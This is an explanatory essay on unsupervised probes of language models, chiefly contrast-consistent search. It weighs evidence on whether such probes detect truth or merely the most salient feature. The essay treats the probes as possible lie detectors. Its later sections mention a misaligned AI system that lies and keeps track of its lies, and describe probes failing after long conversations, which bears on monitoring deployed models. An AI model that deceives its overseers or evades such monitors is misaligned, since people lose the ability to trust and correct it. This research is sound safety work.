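# Whether Unsupervised Probes of Language Models Find Semantic Content or the Easiest Feature to Extract

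## How a probe is trained without labels, and two explanations of what it finds

An unsupervised probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations without labels for the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known training method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS searches for a feature that fits a logical relation truth must satisfy, which is that if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is the wrong one. The resulting probes answered questions somewhat more accurately than the models' own outputs did, and researchers have since disagreed about why. One explanation is that this relation leads the probe to what the model represents as true. The other is that many features fit the relation, and training finds whichever is easiest to extract.

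### Activations, features and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list from its previous version and the lists of other tokens. An activation is the list the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. In GPT-J, one of the models Burns and colleagues tested, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

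Most work on probes uses the activation of the last token. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "The earth is round". If the model computes and stores whether that sentence is true, it can store this at "round" but not at "The", because the activation at "The" can't depend on the words that follow.

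A feature is a property of the input that someone can read from the numbers in an activation, such as the text's language, its sentiment, its final word, or perhaps its truth. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in that space. Texts that have the feature lie further along that direction than texts that lack it. A linear probe uses this direction to detect the feature. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a large positive total comes close to 1. Training a probe means choosing the weights and the constant, without changing the language model.

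A weighted sum can compute very little on its own, so if a linear probe succeeds, the activations must already contain the information in a simple form.

### Why anyone would leave out the labels

To train a truth probe, researchers usually collect statements, have people label them true or false, and adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels. This fails when people do not know the answers, which is the case Burns and colleagues had in mind. Models may repeat human mistakes if they are trained to imitate people, or produce errors that raters cannot detect if they are trained to earn good ratings. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the same reason for continuing to work on unsupervised methods, and expect the problem to grow as models take on tasks where human feedback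 is less reliable.

Labels have another defect, even where people know the answers, because they record what people believe and the aim is to find what the model represents. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supervised probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only when the labeller was right. A probe could do just as well by detecting "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks", since these properties nearly coincide with truth on a set of uncontroversial statements. Their own supervised probes show that the learned property can be narrow. Using the last layer of Meta's LLaMA 30b, the probes classified 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of a set made by negating such statements, which is worse than guessing. It is also unclear how to produce the right labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the main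 critique of CCS, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

Some unsupervised methods don't use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presented an algorithm that was competitive with training on human labels on tasks involving common misconceptions, school mathematics and judging helpfulness. The algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, so it uses the model's output probabilities, whereas CCS uses activations.

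### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from a question with two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher turns it into a contrast pair, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and the researcher does not need to know which. The answers can also be other words, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2" for a multiple-choice question. Burns and colleagues took up to 1,000 questions from each dataset and trained on 60% of them.

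The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the last token's activation at a chosen layer, called φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text. These activations differ in at least two ways. They follow different answer words, and one comes from a true text while the other comes from a false one. The difference in answer word is much more obvious. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would also satisfy the search perfectly, because its values for the two texts would always be opposite.

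Normalisation is meant to keep the probe from detecting which answer word was used. The researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", so that both groups have an average of zero. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but they regard this step as less essential.

The normalisation removes only the difference between the averages for plain and negated sentences, and a network with a hidden layer can exploit the differences that remain. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain sentences and their negations, using a network with a hidden layer of 100 units instead of a single weighted sum. At the last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probe learned to detect negation despite the normalisation. Its output averaged 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones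 was 55%.

The step also depends on the right answer being "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If "Yes" were correct for every question in the training set, the average "Yes" activation would contain both truth and the answer word, and the subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so they did not have this problem. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a later research post, showed that CCS does perform worse on unbalanced training sets, and argued that it might therefore not be truly unsupervised.

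Next comes the probe. It applies the same weights and constant to both halves of a pair and returns two numbers, p⁺ and p⁻, which are supposed to be the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far these outputs are from what one wants. For a single pair the CCS loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

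and the total is the average over all pairs. The first term measures consistency: the probability of "Yes" should equal one minus the probability of "No". The second measures confidence, and it is small when at least one of the two outputs is near 0. Three cases show how the terms work together.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
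| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |

The outputs 0.9 and 0.2 are close to what the method is meant to produce. The loss needs a confidence term because a probe that always returns 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless. The outputs 0.9 and 0.9 would mean that both answers are probably true. A probe gives outputs like these when it uses only something the two halves share, such as the topic of the question or the length of the review. The loss penalises such a probe, but a probe can still use the shared feature by combining it with the answer word. Suppose it gives 1 to "positive" after a long review and to "negative" after a short one, and 0 to the other two combinations. Its outputs are then opposite within every pair and the loss is zero, but the answer it picks depends only on the length of the review. A linear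 probe can do this if the activations already contain the combination in a simple form.

Training starts with random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds from each of ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The formula's confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so the pair (0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.02 while its mirror image (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, calculated that a probe forced to give one constant output does best at 0.4, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues removed the bias by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ when taking the minimum, which gives both mirror images a loss of 0.02. The change matters little to the dispute, but it means that losses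 in different papers are not always comparable.

The trained probe's answer to a question is based on the average of its two estimates of "Yes", one from each half of the pair: ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)). Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as a "Yes", provided a high output means "true".

The loss does not guarantee that a high output means the text is true. If the two outputs are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the average drops to 0.15 and the answer becomes "No". A probe that gives 1 to every truth and a probe that gives 1 to every falsehood both reach a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe both ways on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy, so a probe that gets 30% of its answers right is reported as 70% accurate. Roger observes that this uses one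 bit of information from the test labels.

In principle, the bit could come from logic. If the probe tracks truth and puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false sentence, and the side where the probe puts that sentence is the false side. This procedure works only if the model can handle conjunctions. Burns and colleagues describe it but, for simplicity, did not use it in their evaluations.

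Labels also influence the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS performed best on an unmodified set of school mathematics problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the full paper on the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, reports the best CCS accuracy over all layers and both directions. Such choices are reasonable when the aim is to test CCS at its best, but they mean that published accuracies for "unsupervised" probes depend slightly on labels.

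### Two simpler methods, a ceiling and a floor

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency loss. For each contrast pair, they subtracted one normalised activation from the other, which largely cancels out whatever the two texts have in common. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, and classified each pair by whether its difference was positive or negative along that direction.

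Suppose the differences vary along two independent directions, A with variance 4 and B with variance 1. Along a direction at angle α from A, the variance is 4cos²α + sin²α, or 1 + 3cos²α. This is 4 along A, 2.5 halfway between, and 1 along B, so the top component is A, whatever A and B represent. If A is truth, the probe answers the questions. But if A is whether the answer agrees with an opinion quoted earlier in the text, and B is truth, the probe measures only agreement with that opinion.

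Farquhar and colleagues added k-means clustering, which places two centres among the pair differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the same example, suppose the feature along A takes the values ±2 and the feature along B takes the values ±1, so their variances are 4 and 1. The differences then form four groups, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Splitting them by A puts every point at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, compared with 4 for splitting them by B. Since k-means is designed to make these distances small, it favours A, although a poor choice of starting centres can leave it stuck with B.

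Neither method has an explicit term for consistency under negation, but the principal-component method includes one implicitly. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction, each averaging zero after normalisation. The variance of s⁺ − s⁻ is the average of (s⁺)², plus the average of (s⁻)², minus twice the average of s⁺s⁻. The squares are large when the halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the variance when the halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So even if CCS and the top component give similar answers, negation may still play a part, because the contrast pairs already build it into the data. EleutherAI, a research group, later used the principal-component method as the starting point for a technique called VINC-S.

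Researchers judge a probe's accuracy against a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the accuracy of a supervised probe, usually logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations. If the supervised probe does badly, a linear probe without labels has little to find. In the original experiments, the supervised probe averaged 83.7% and CCS averaged 71.2%.

A baseline of 50% is too low for judging a probe's accuracy. Each probe is scored with both assignments of true and false and keeps the better score, so a result of 40% becomes 60%. In some activations, many directions also separate true from false. Roger therefore measured probes with random, untrained weights, which averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that this probably does not hold for most models and datasets, and that going from 75% to 95% still removes four out of five errors. Both points are fair, but random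 probes can still serve as the baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues later used them that way.

### The semantic explanation and the easiest-feature explanation

According to the semantic explanation, the probe's outputs are opposite because the two sentences in a pair contradict each other, and the probe reads a proposition that the model represents. Representing truth is useful to a language model, and a model that represents whether answers are true must treat "Yes" and "No" to the same question as opposites. Topic, length and style are the same in both halves of a pair, so they cannot produce opposite outputs by themselves, and normalisation is meant to hide the answer word, which they might otherwise combine with to do so. The remaining feature must differ between the halves and favour "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others, as correctness does. Burns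 and colleagues argue that few other features in a language model are likely to have this structure. Probes trained on one kind of question also often work on quite different kinds, with different answer words, which fits this explanation.

According to the easiest-feature explanation, many other features qualify too. Besides agreeing or disagreeing with the facts, an answer can agree or disagree with an opinion quoted in the prompt, with what most people believe, or with what some character would say. Each kind of agreement also differs between the halves, and each favours "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any binary feature of the questions, including one that both halves share, can reach the lowest possible loss, so the loss does not determine what the probe finds. They attribute what it finds to inductive biases, which are tendencies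 that come from the prompt, the training algorithm and the model. They conclude that existing methods seem to discover "whatever feature of the activations is most prominent".

Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defense of unsupervised probes, that the rival features are few enough to list in full, so that one could pick out the model's own view. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of a great many political groups, cultures and famous people. In experiments that also bear on the number of rivals, Roger trained a CCS probe, then another with a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Burns answered that probes pointing in different directions might still sort statements into the same two groups, which would make them one feature for practical purposes. High accuracy in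 every round doesn't rule this out, because one would also expect it from 20 copies of a single feature.

Burns and colleagues themselves maintain that truth is salient, and they cite the success of the top principal component as evidence. When truth is the easiest feature to extract, both explanations predict an accurate probe. Their predictions differ only on data where another feature is easier to extract.

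The easiest feature to extract can also be semantic. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined COPA, a dataset in which the model has to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. In one item, a host serves dinner, and the options are "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious". Llama 2's activations separated bad outcomes from good ones along the direction with the strongest contrast. The next direction identified the right answer 70% of the time. Sentiment is part of what those sentences mean, so a probe that finds sentiment has found semantic content, but not truth.

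### Three senses of "easy"

Writers on both sides use "prominent", "salient" and "easy to find" rather freely, and at least three properties go under these names.

A feature can be easy to extract because the activations vary a great deal along its direction. This is salience in the strict sense, and by definition it determines the top principal component. Burns and colleagues warn that variance is not intrinsic to how a network behaves. If we multiply every value along B in the example above by three and have the next layer divide by three, the model behaves exactly as before, but B now has a variance of 9 and replaces A as the top component. They devised a variant, bimodal salience search, that avoids this problem by comparing the variance within two clusters to the total variance, a ratio that rescaling does not change.

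A feature can also be easy because it is extractable, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from little data. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs and found that it sometimes did well with a single pair, though results varied widely between datasets. A feature may be readable without being salient. When Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, a Google model, on naming the topic of a text, logistic regression with labels solved the task, while every unsupervised method stayed near chance. The topic was linearly readable, but they suggest that it was not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

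In the remaining sense, a feature is easy to extract if gradient descent reaches it from a random start more readily than it reaches others. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS 30 times on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) ran CCS 100 times on Google's Gemma 3 and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of a held-out set of factual questions correctly. That filter is sensible for the paper's purpose, but applying it requires knowing the answers.

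Gradient descent tends to move the probe towards directions of high variance. In the example, suppose that the two halves of each pair lie at +1 and −1 along A, and at +0.5 and −0.5 along B. With a weight of 1 on A alone, the probe returns 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. With a weight of 1 on B alone, it returns 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of about 0.14. Doubling the weight on B would bring its loss down to A's, but for weights of the same size A gives the lower loss, so training tends to drift towards A. Schouten and Bloem traced this tendency to the confidence term. On film reviews, probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no component along the directions of highest variance, and adding the confidence term turned them towards those directions.

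The principal-component method always picks the feature with the most variance, but CCS only tends to. Schouten and Bloem tested both on activations from the full stop after the answer. The top principal component scored 56%, 51% and 53% on comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews, which is close to guessing, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. CCS found truth even though it lay along the fourth principal component in the first dataset and the second in the other two.

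## Accuracy on labelled test sets and comparison with simpler methods

The first evidence for the semantic explanation came from test scores. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small by today's standards, and ten datasets with known answers. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which generates the reply. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, while GPT-J has only a decoder and predicts text from left to right, as most current chat models do. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia texts, whether one sentence follows from another, the endings of short stories, questions about a passage, and common sense. Each dataset had about nine differently worded prompts.

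The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer word it gives the higher probability. Models tend to favour one answer word whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues moved the threshold until half the answers fell on each side. This calibration, which works because the datasets were balanced, raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

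| Model | Asking the model (calibrated) | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

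The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four points more accurate on average than asking the model, but most of that gain came from T5, which improved by 12.7 points. The other four models improved by less than two points on average. Accuracy also depended less on the wording of the prompt with CCS, as the standard deviation across prompts fell from 6.1 to 3.2 points.

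CCS was especially inaccurate on GPT-J. When Burns and colleagues trained it on all ten datasets at once, it scored 62.1% on GPT-J and 84.8% on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training in question answering. Logistic regression shows that GPT-J's activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed. The choice of layer may partly explain this. When Roger added phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while logistic regression did not. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of such a model keeps mainly what the model needs to predict the next token.

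### Transfer between datasets and misleading prompts

A probe can score well on one dataset by relying on a quirk of that dataset. Burns and colleagues therefore trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes transferred even when the answer words changed, for example from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No". Roger later trained a single probe on several datasets and found it about as accurate as a separate probe for each.

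This is among the strongest accuracy evidence for the semantic explanation. A probe that detected enthusiastic wording in reviews would have no obvious way to tell whether an encyclopedia entry describes a company or an animal. The datasets must share some property that the probe detects, and correctness is the natural candidate.

Two choices in the method helped raise the transfer scores. Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of each dataset separately, so the probe was partly adjusted to the new data. They also scored the predictions on each test set under both possible labellings and kept the better score, so a probe whose high outputs meant "right" for reviews and "wrong" for stories would still count as transferring. The original paper did not measure how well random probes transfer.

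The shared property could also be something other than truth, such as the answer the model is about to give or the answer most people would give. Burns and colleagues used the misleading-prompt test to try to rule out the first possibility. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the model to imitate the pattern and answer wrongly even if it represented the right answer internally. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe that only read off the model's next word should have become less accurate along with the model, so at least in this case CCS was using something else.

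The result is narrow because UnifiedQA was the only model whose answers became much less accurate, and GPT-J's even improved. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because the format was unfamiliar, not because the model imitated false answers. Their main figure for CCS accuracy comes from the encoder. In the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

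A more basic limitation is that the prefix was the same for every question, so it could not favour "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. The probe therefore had no rival answer to learn from it, and normalisation subtracts much of what all the texts have in common. This means the easiest-feature explanation also predicts that the probe will stay accurate despite the prefix. Simpler methods stayed accurate too. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 76.7% for the top principal component and rose from 80.0% to 83.4% for bimodal salience search.

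In another experiment, Burns and colleagues distinguished the probe's performance from the model's output more clearly. They used a DeBERTa model trained only to fill in masked words and put the answer word in the middle of the text, where the model's final output should contain little information about it. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for a classifier built from that output, so CCS does not simply copy the output. But a probe that combined the review's sentiment with the answer word would achieve the same accuracy.

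### How much the consistency loss contributes

CCS was supposed to work because its loss expresses a logical property of truth. If so, methods without that loss should do clearly worse. Farquhar and colleagues cite a comparison by Scott Emmons, who pointed out in 2023 that the principal-component method was 97–98% as accurate as CCS in the original paper's results. That ratio slightly overstates how close the two methods are, because guessing is already 50% accurate. Above that baseline, the top principal component gained 20.1 points and CCS gained 21.2, so the component's gain was 95% as large. The average also leaves out T0, on which the principal component trailed by 12 points. Still, the results strongly support Emmons's conclusion that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, and that standard statistical methods can achieve most of the rest.

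The contrast pairs still involve negation, but the comparison weakens the claim that a loss based on the logic of truth finds something ordinary methods would miss.

Schouten and Bloem tested the CCS loss more directly by deleting one of its two terms at a time. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
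|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which was meant to capture the logic, performs poorly on its own. Schouten and Bloem explain that along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every output is close to 0.5. The outputs for the two halves of a pair therefore add up to about 1 whatever the content of the pair, which makes the consistency term easy to satisfy. The confidence term helps because it favours high-variance directions, where the contrast between right and wrong answers usually lies.

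Roger found another sign that consistency is not what makes the probes accurate. On questions outside the training set, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from returning 0.4 for every text. The probes often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, but they could still pick the right answer. For example, if a probe outputs 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.80 for "No", the loss is (0.99 − 0.20)² + 0.80², or about 1.26, but the average is ½(0.99 + 0.20) = 0.595, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, because the method is meant to sort answers into two groups. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the answers, but a probe that violates the consistency condition on new questions is poor evidence that the condition led it to truth.

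Farquhar and colleagues compared the individual predictions of CCS and the principal-component method. In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two methods with accuracies a and b and independent errors should agree on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. If both are 80% accurate, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

I would not expect this alone to persuade a defender of CCS, and it should not. Two methods can easily agree more often than if they were independent, since even quite different methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. The accuracy figures strengthen the case. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and the top principal component generally matched or beat CCS across layers, and varied less with the random start. The clear exceptions are the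 activations at the full stop, described above, where CCS succeeded and the top component failed.

### What random and repeated probes reveal

CCS beat Roger's random probes, but his experiment with repeated probes is harder to interpret. On UnifiedQA, removing the first probe's direction and training again lowered average accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Burns suggested that the later probes could be finding the same feature again. For example, suppose right answers cluster tightly around (1, 1) and wrong answers around (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them perfectly, and so does one that uses only the second, so two probes at right angles can pick up the same difference.

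Roger's next experiment is consistent with this explanation. He subtracted the average activation of false texts from the average for true texts and removed the resulting direction from the activations. In the example, that direction is the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression then fell to about 50%. One direction therefore contained all the information that a linear probe could use. CCS had not found exactly that direction, since if it had, removing the CCS direction would have lowered accuracy just as much.

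Neither result establishes how many features there are. If truth and common belief coincide on a dataset, the difference between the averages contains both, so removing it removes both. The experiments do show that more than one probe can reach high accuracy on the same dataset.

### The wording of the prompt

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues added no distracting feature. They trained probes on Chinchilla using three prompts for questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The second began with an instruction that included "Interpret each question literally, and as a question about the real world". The third attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith.

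Accuracy was poor with the default prompt. Both longer prompts raised it, especially for k-means and the top principal component. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details. Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and a defender of the semantic explanation could reply that an instruction to avoid myths may cause Chinchilla to do so. On that view, the prompt changes what the model represents, and the probe detects it accurately.

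I find that answer plausible, but it doesn't make the method useful for learning things people do not know. Someone has to choose the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues could see that the literal prompt was better because they had the right answers, and without those answers there is no principled reason to prefer it. The effect was also less consistent on other models. Accuracy on T5-11B mostly stayed near chance with every prompt, and on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the clearest gain was for k-means with the professor prompt.

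It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure, because the prompts end in different ways. Some end in a statement that is true or false of the review, such as "the sentiment of this example is positive". Others end in a reply to a question. On TruthfulQA, the correct reply to a proposed answer that repeats a myth is "False", so a correct reply can follow a false claim. The truth of a statement and the correctness of a reply are different properties, and a model may well represent them separately. A probe that scores well on a mixture of such prompts might track either property, a blend of the two, or merely combinations of words, such as "awesome" in the review and "positive" in the answer.

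### Results on newer models

Later work has reproduced the 2022 successes on easy datasets but found larger failures on others. On Llama 2, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes averaged 99% accuracy on city locations and 93% on Amazon reviews when applied to the answer token. They averaged 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compared CCS with its own unsupervised algorithm on Llama 3 models. CCS reached 67% accuracy at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The newer algorithm reached 77%, 91% and 68% on the same tasks, and the models scored about 48%, 60% and 50% when asked directly. CCS therefore improved on direct questioning by about 19 points in mathematics and about three points on each of the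 other tasks. The comparison between the two algorithms is not quite even, because the newer one can use the whole model while CCS has only a weighted sum of activations. Still, the results show that the models could do much better on these tasks without labels than they did with CCS.

The most damaging result is that CCS probes can fail when a conversation precedes the question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested the 70 probes that had passed the accuracy filter described above, which used questions with nothing before them. It put the same kind of question after long conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model makes extravagant claims about chakras. Many of the probes fell below chance, even on basic science questions, although Gemma 3 itself still answered 95%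 of those basic questions correctly, down from 99%.

The 2022 probe stayed accurate when the model faltered, but the Gemma probes failed even though the model stayed accurate. An important difference is that Burns and colleagues seem to have trained their probes on texts that already contained the misleading prefix, whereas the Gemma probes had to generalize from an empty context to a long conversation. That is a harder test, but monitoring a deployed model would require a probe that passes it.

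On questions about chakras, the model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero after the conversation, and the CCS probes were also generally near or below chance. If the probes had been tracking a stable representation of truth, their answers should have differed from the model's here.

### Test sets on which truth stands out

None of the accuracy figures shows which explanation is right, because on most of these datasets truth is also the easiest feature to extract. Suppose a probe has a 90% chance of being accurate on film reviews if the semantic explanation is right. Suppose it has the same chance if the easiest-feature explanation is right, because the contrast pairs leave the right answer as the largest remaining difference. Finding that the probe is accurate then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, and neither does finding the same result on more datasets of this kind.

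Schouten and Bloem found evidence that this is a fair description of the usual test sets. When they read the answer token, the top principal component alone scored between 87% and 100% on the five datasets in the second table, which are the ones where CCS did best. On RTE, the top component scored 49%, the second 68%, and the median CCS probe 50%, so the more accurate component was not the most salient one.

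Canavan and colleagues argue that standard datasets lead to overoptimistic results. Often no feature in them is more salient than truth, the training sets are balanced, and every item has an answer that the model can give. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance alone made CCS considerably less accurate on film reviews once one answer was right for 80% of the training questions, and on RTE once it was right for 90%. A user without labels would not know how unbalanced the questions were, or whether truth was the most salient difference between the answers.

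## Arguments from what sentences mean

Accuracy on ordinary test sets fits both explanations, so a defender of CCS needs another reason to expect the probe to find truth. Burns argued that because the word "not" makes some true sentences false and some false sentences true, a feature that picks out the true sentence in every contrast pair must depend on what the sentences say about the world.

### Why there might be only a few candidates

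Burns expects language models to represent truth because it helps them predict text. If the statements in a document have been true so far, the next ones probably will be too. Burns thinks this also holds for models that know more than people do. Suppose someone gives such a model a list of very hard questions with correct answers that no human could have worked out, followed by one more question. A good predictor should continue with another correct answer, which requires it to represent that the earlier ones were correct. Burns put the chance at about 75–80% that future models will represent truth in this way, or that researchers could easily get them to.

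Truth may not be the only feature with the right structure. Burns conceded that a model may also represent what a person would say, and perhaps what a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would say. The models of 2022 may have represented only what a person would say. But computing whether, say, Bill Gates would agree with each sentence in the input is of little use to a model unless the prompt asks about him. If there are few candidate features, researchers could list them by training one probe, then another with low loss whose answers do not correlate with the first probe's, and so on. Burns expected that choosing the right candidate would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would not be many.

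Burns also suggested ways to get these bits without labels. Researchers could use questions that no human can answer to distinguish the model's view from a typical person's. On these questions, a probe for human opinion should return about 0.5 for both halves of a pair, while a probe for the model's view should give confident answers. The CCS loss would favour the second probe because it rewards confidence. When a commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion.

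Recognising the misaligned system is harder. Burns guessed that a lying system must keep track of its lies, so the activations behind its answers should show more clearly where the two candidates disagree than the activations behind the honest answers do. This is only a rough sketch, and it assumes that one can tell the two sets of activations apart.

The plan also fails if there are too many candidates, and another commenter constructed an example where this happens. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the model uses each to store one fact, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can give each number a weight of +1 or −1, which makes 2³ = 8 possible probes. All eight give opposite values to every statement and its negation, but only one marks all the true statements as true. With 4,096 numbers, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ such probes. The commenter expected real models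 to group facts rather than store each one so separately, for example by which political party accepts them. Twenty groups that a probe could reverse independently would give about a million candidates.

Another reply is that a model with limited parameters cannot compute exponentially many features. That is true, but the eight probes in the example are different ways of weighting three stored facts, so they do not require eight computations. A search that checks only for consistency would accept all eight.

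The blog post *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* reports that its author emailed Burns about a similar worry. Burns replied that, empirically, it seems that "the method works rather than finding some weirder features like this", an answer that relies on test accuracy.

### Which rivals pass the consistency test

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that truth is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of logic and probability. They deny that coherence can isolate truth, because other properties are coherent too. Let x be a sentence, P(x) the claim that x has some property P, and Pr any probability function. Then

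Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If the chance that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.7, for example, the chance that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.3. They conclude that a probe could learn "true and commonly believed", or simply "believed by most people", in place of truth.

The identity is correct because the second term is the complement of the first, and the probabilities of a claim and its complement add up to 1. But CCS applies the same probe to the negated sentence instead of taking the complement of the property. If the probe detects "true and commonly believed", its second output is the probability that ¬x is true and commonly believed, Pr(¬x ∧ P(¬x)), which is a different quantity.

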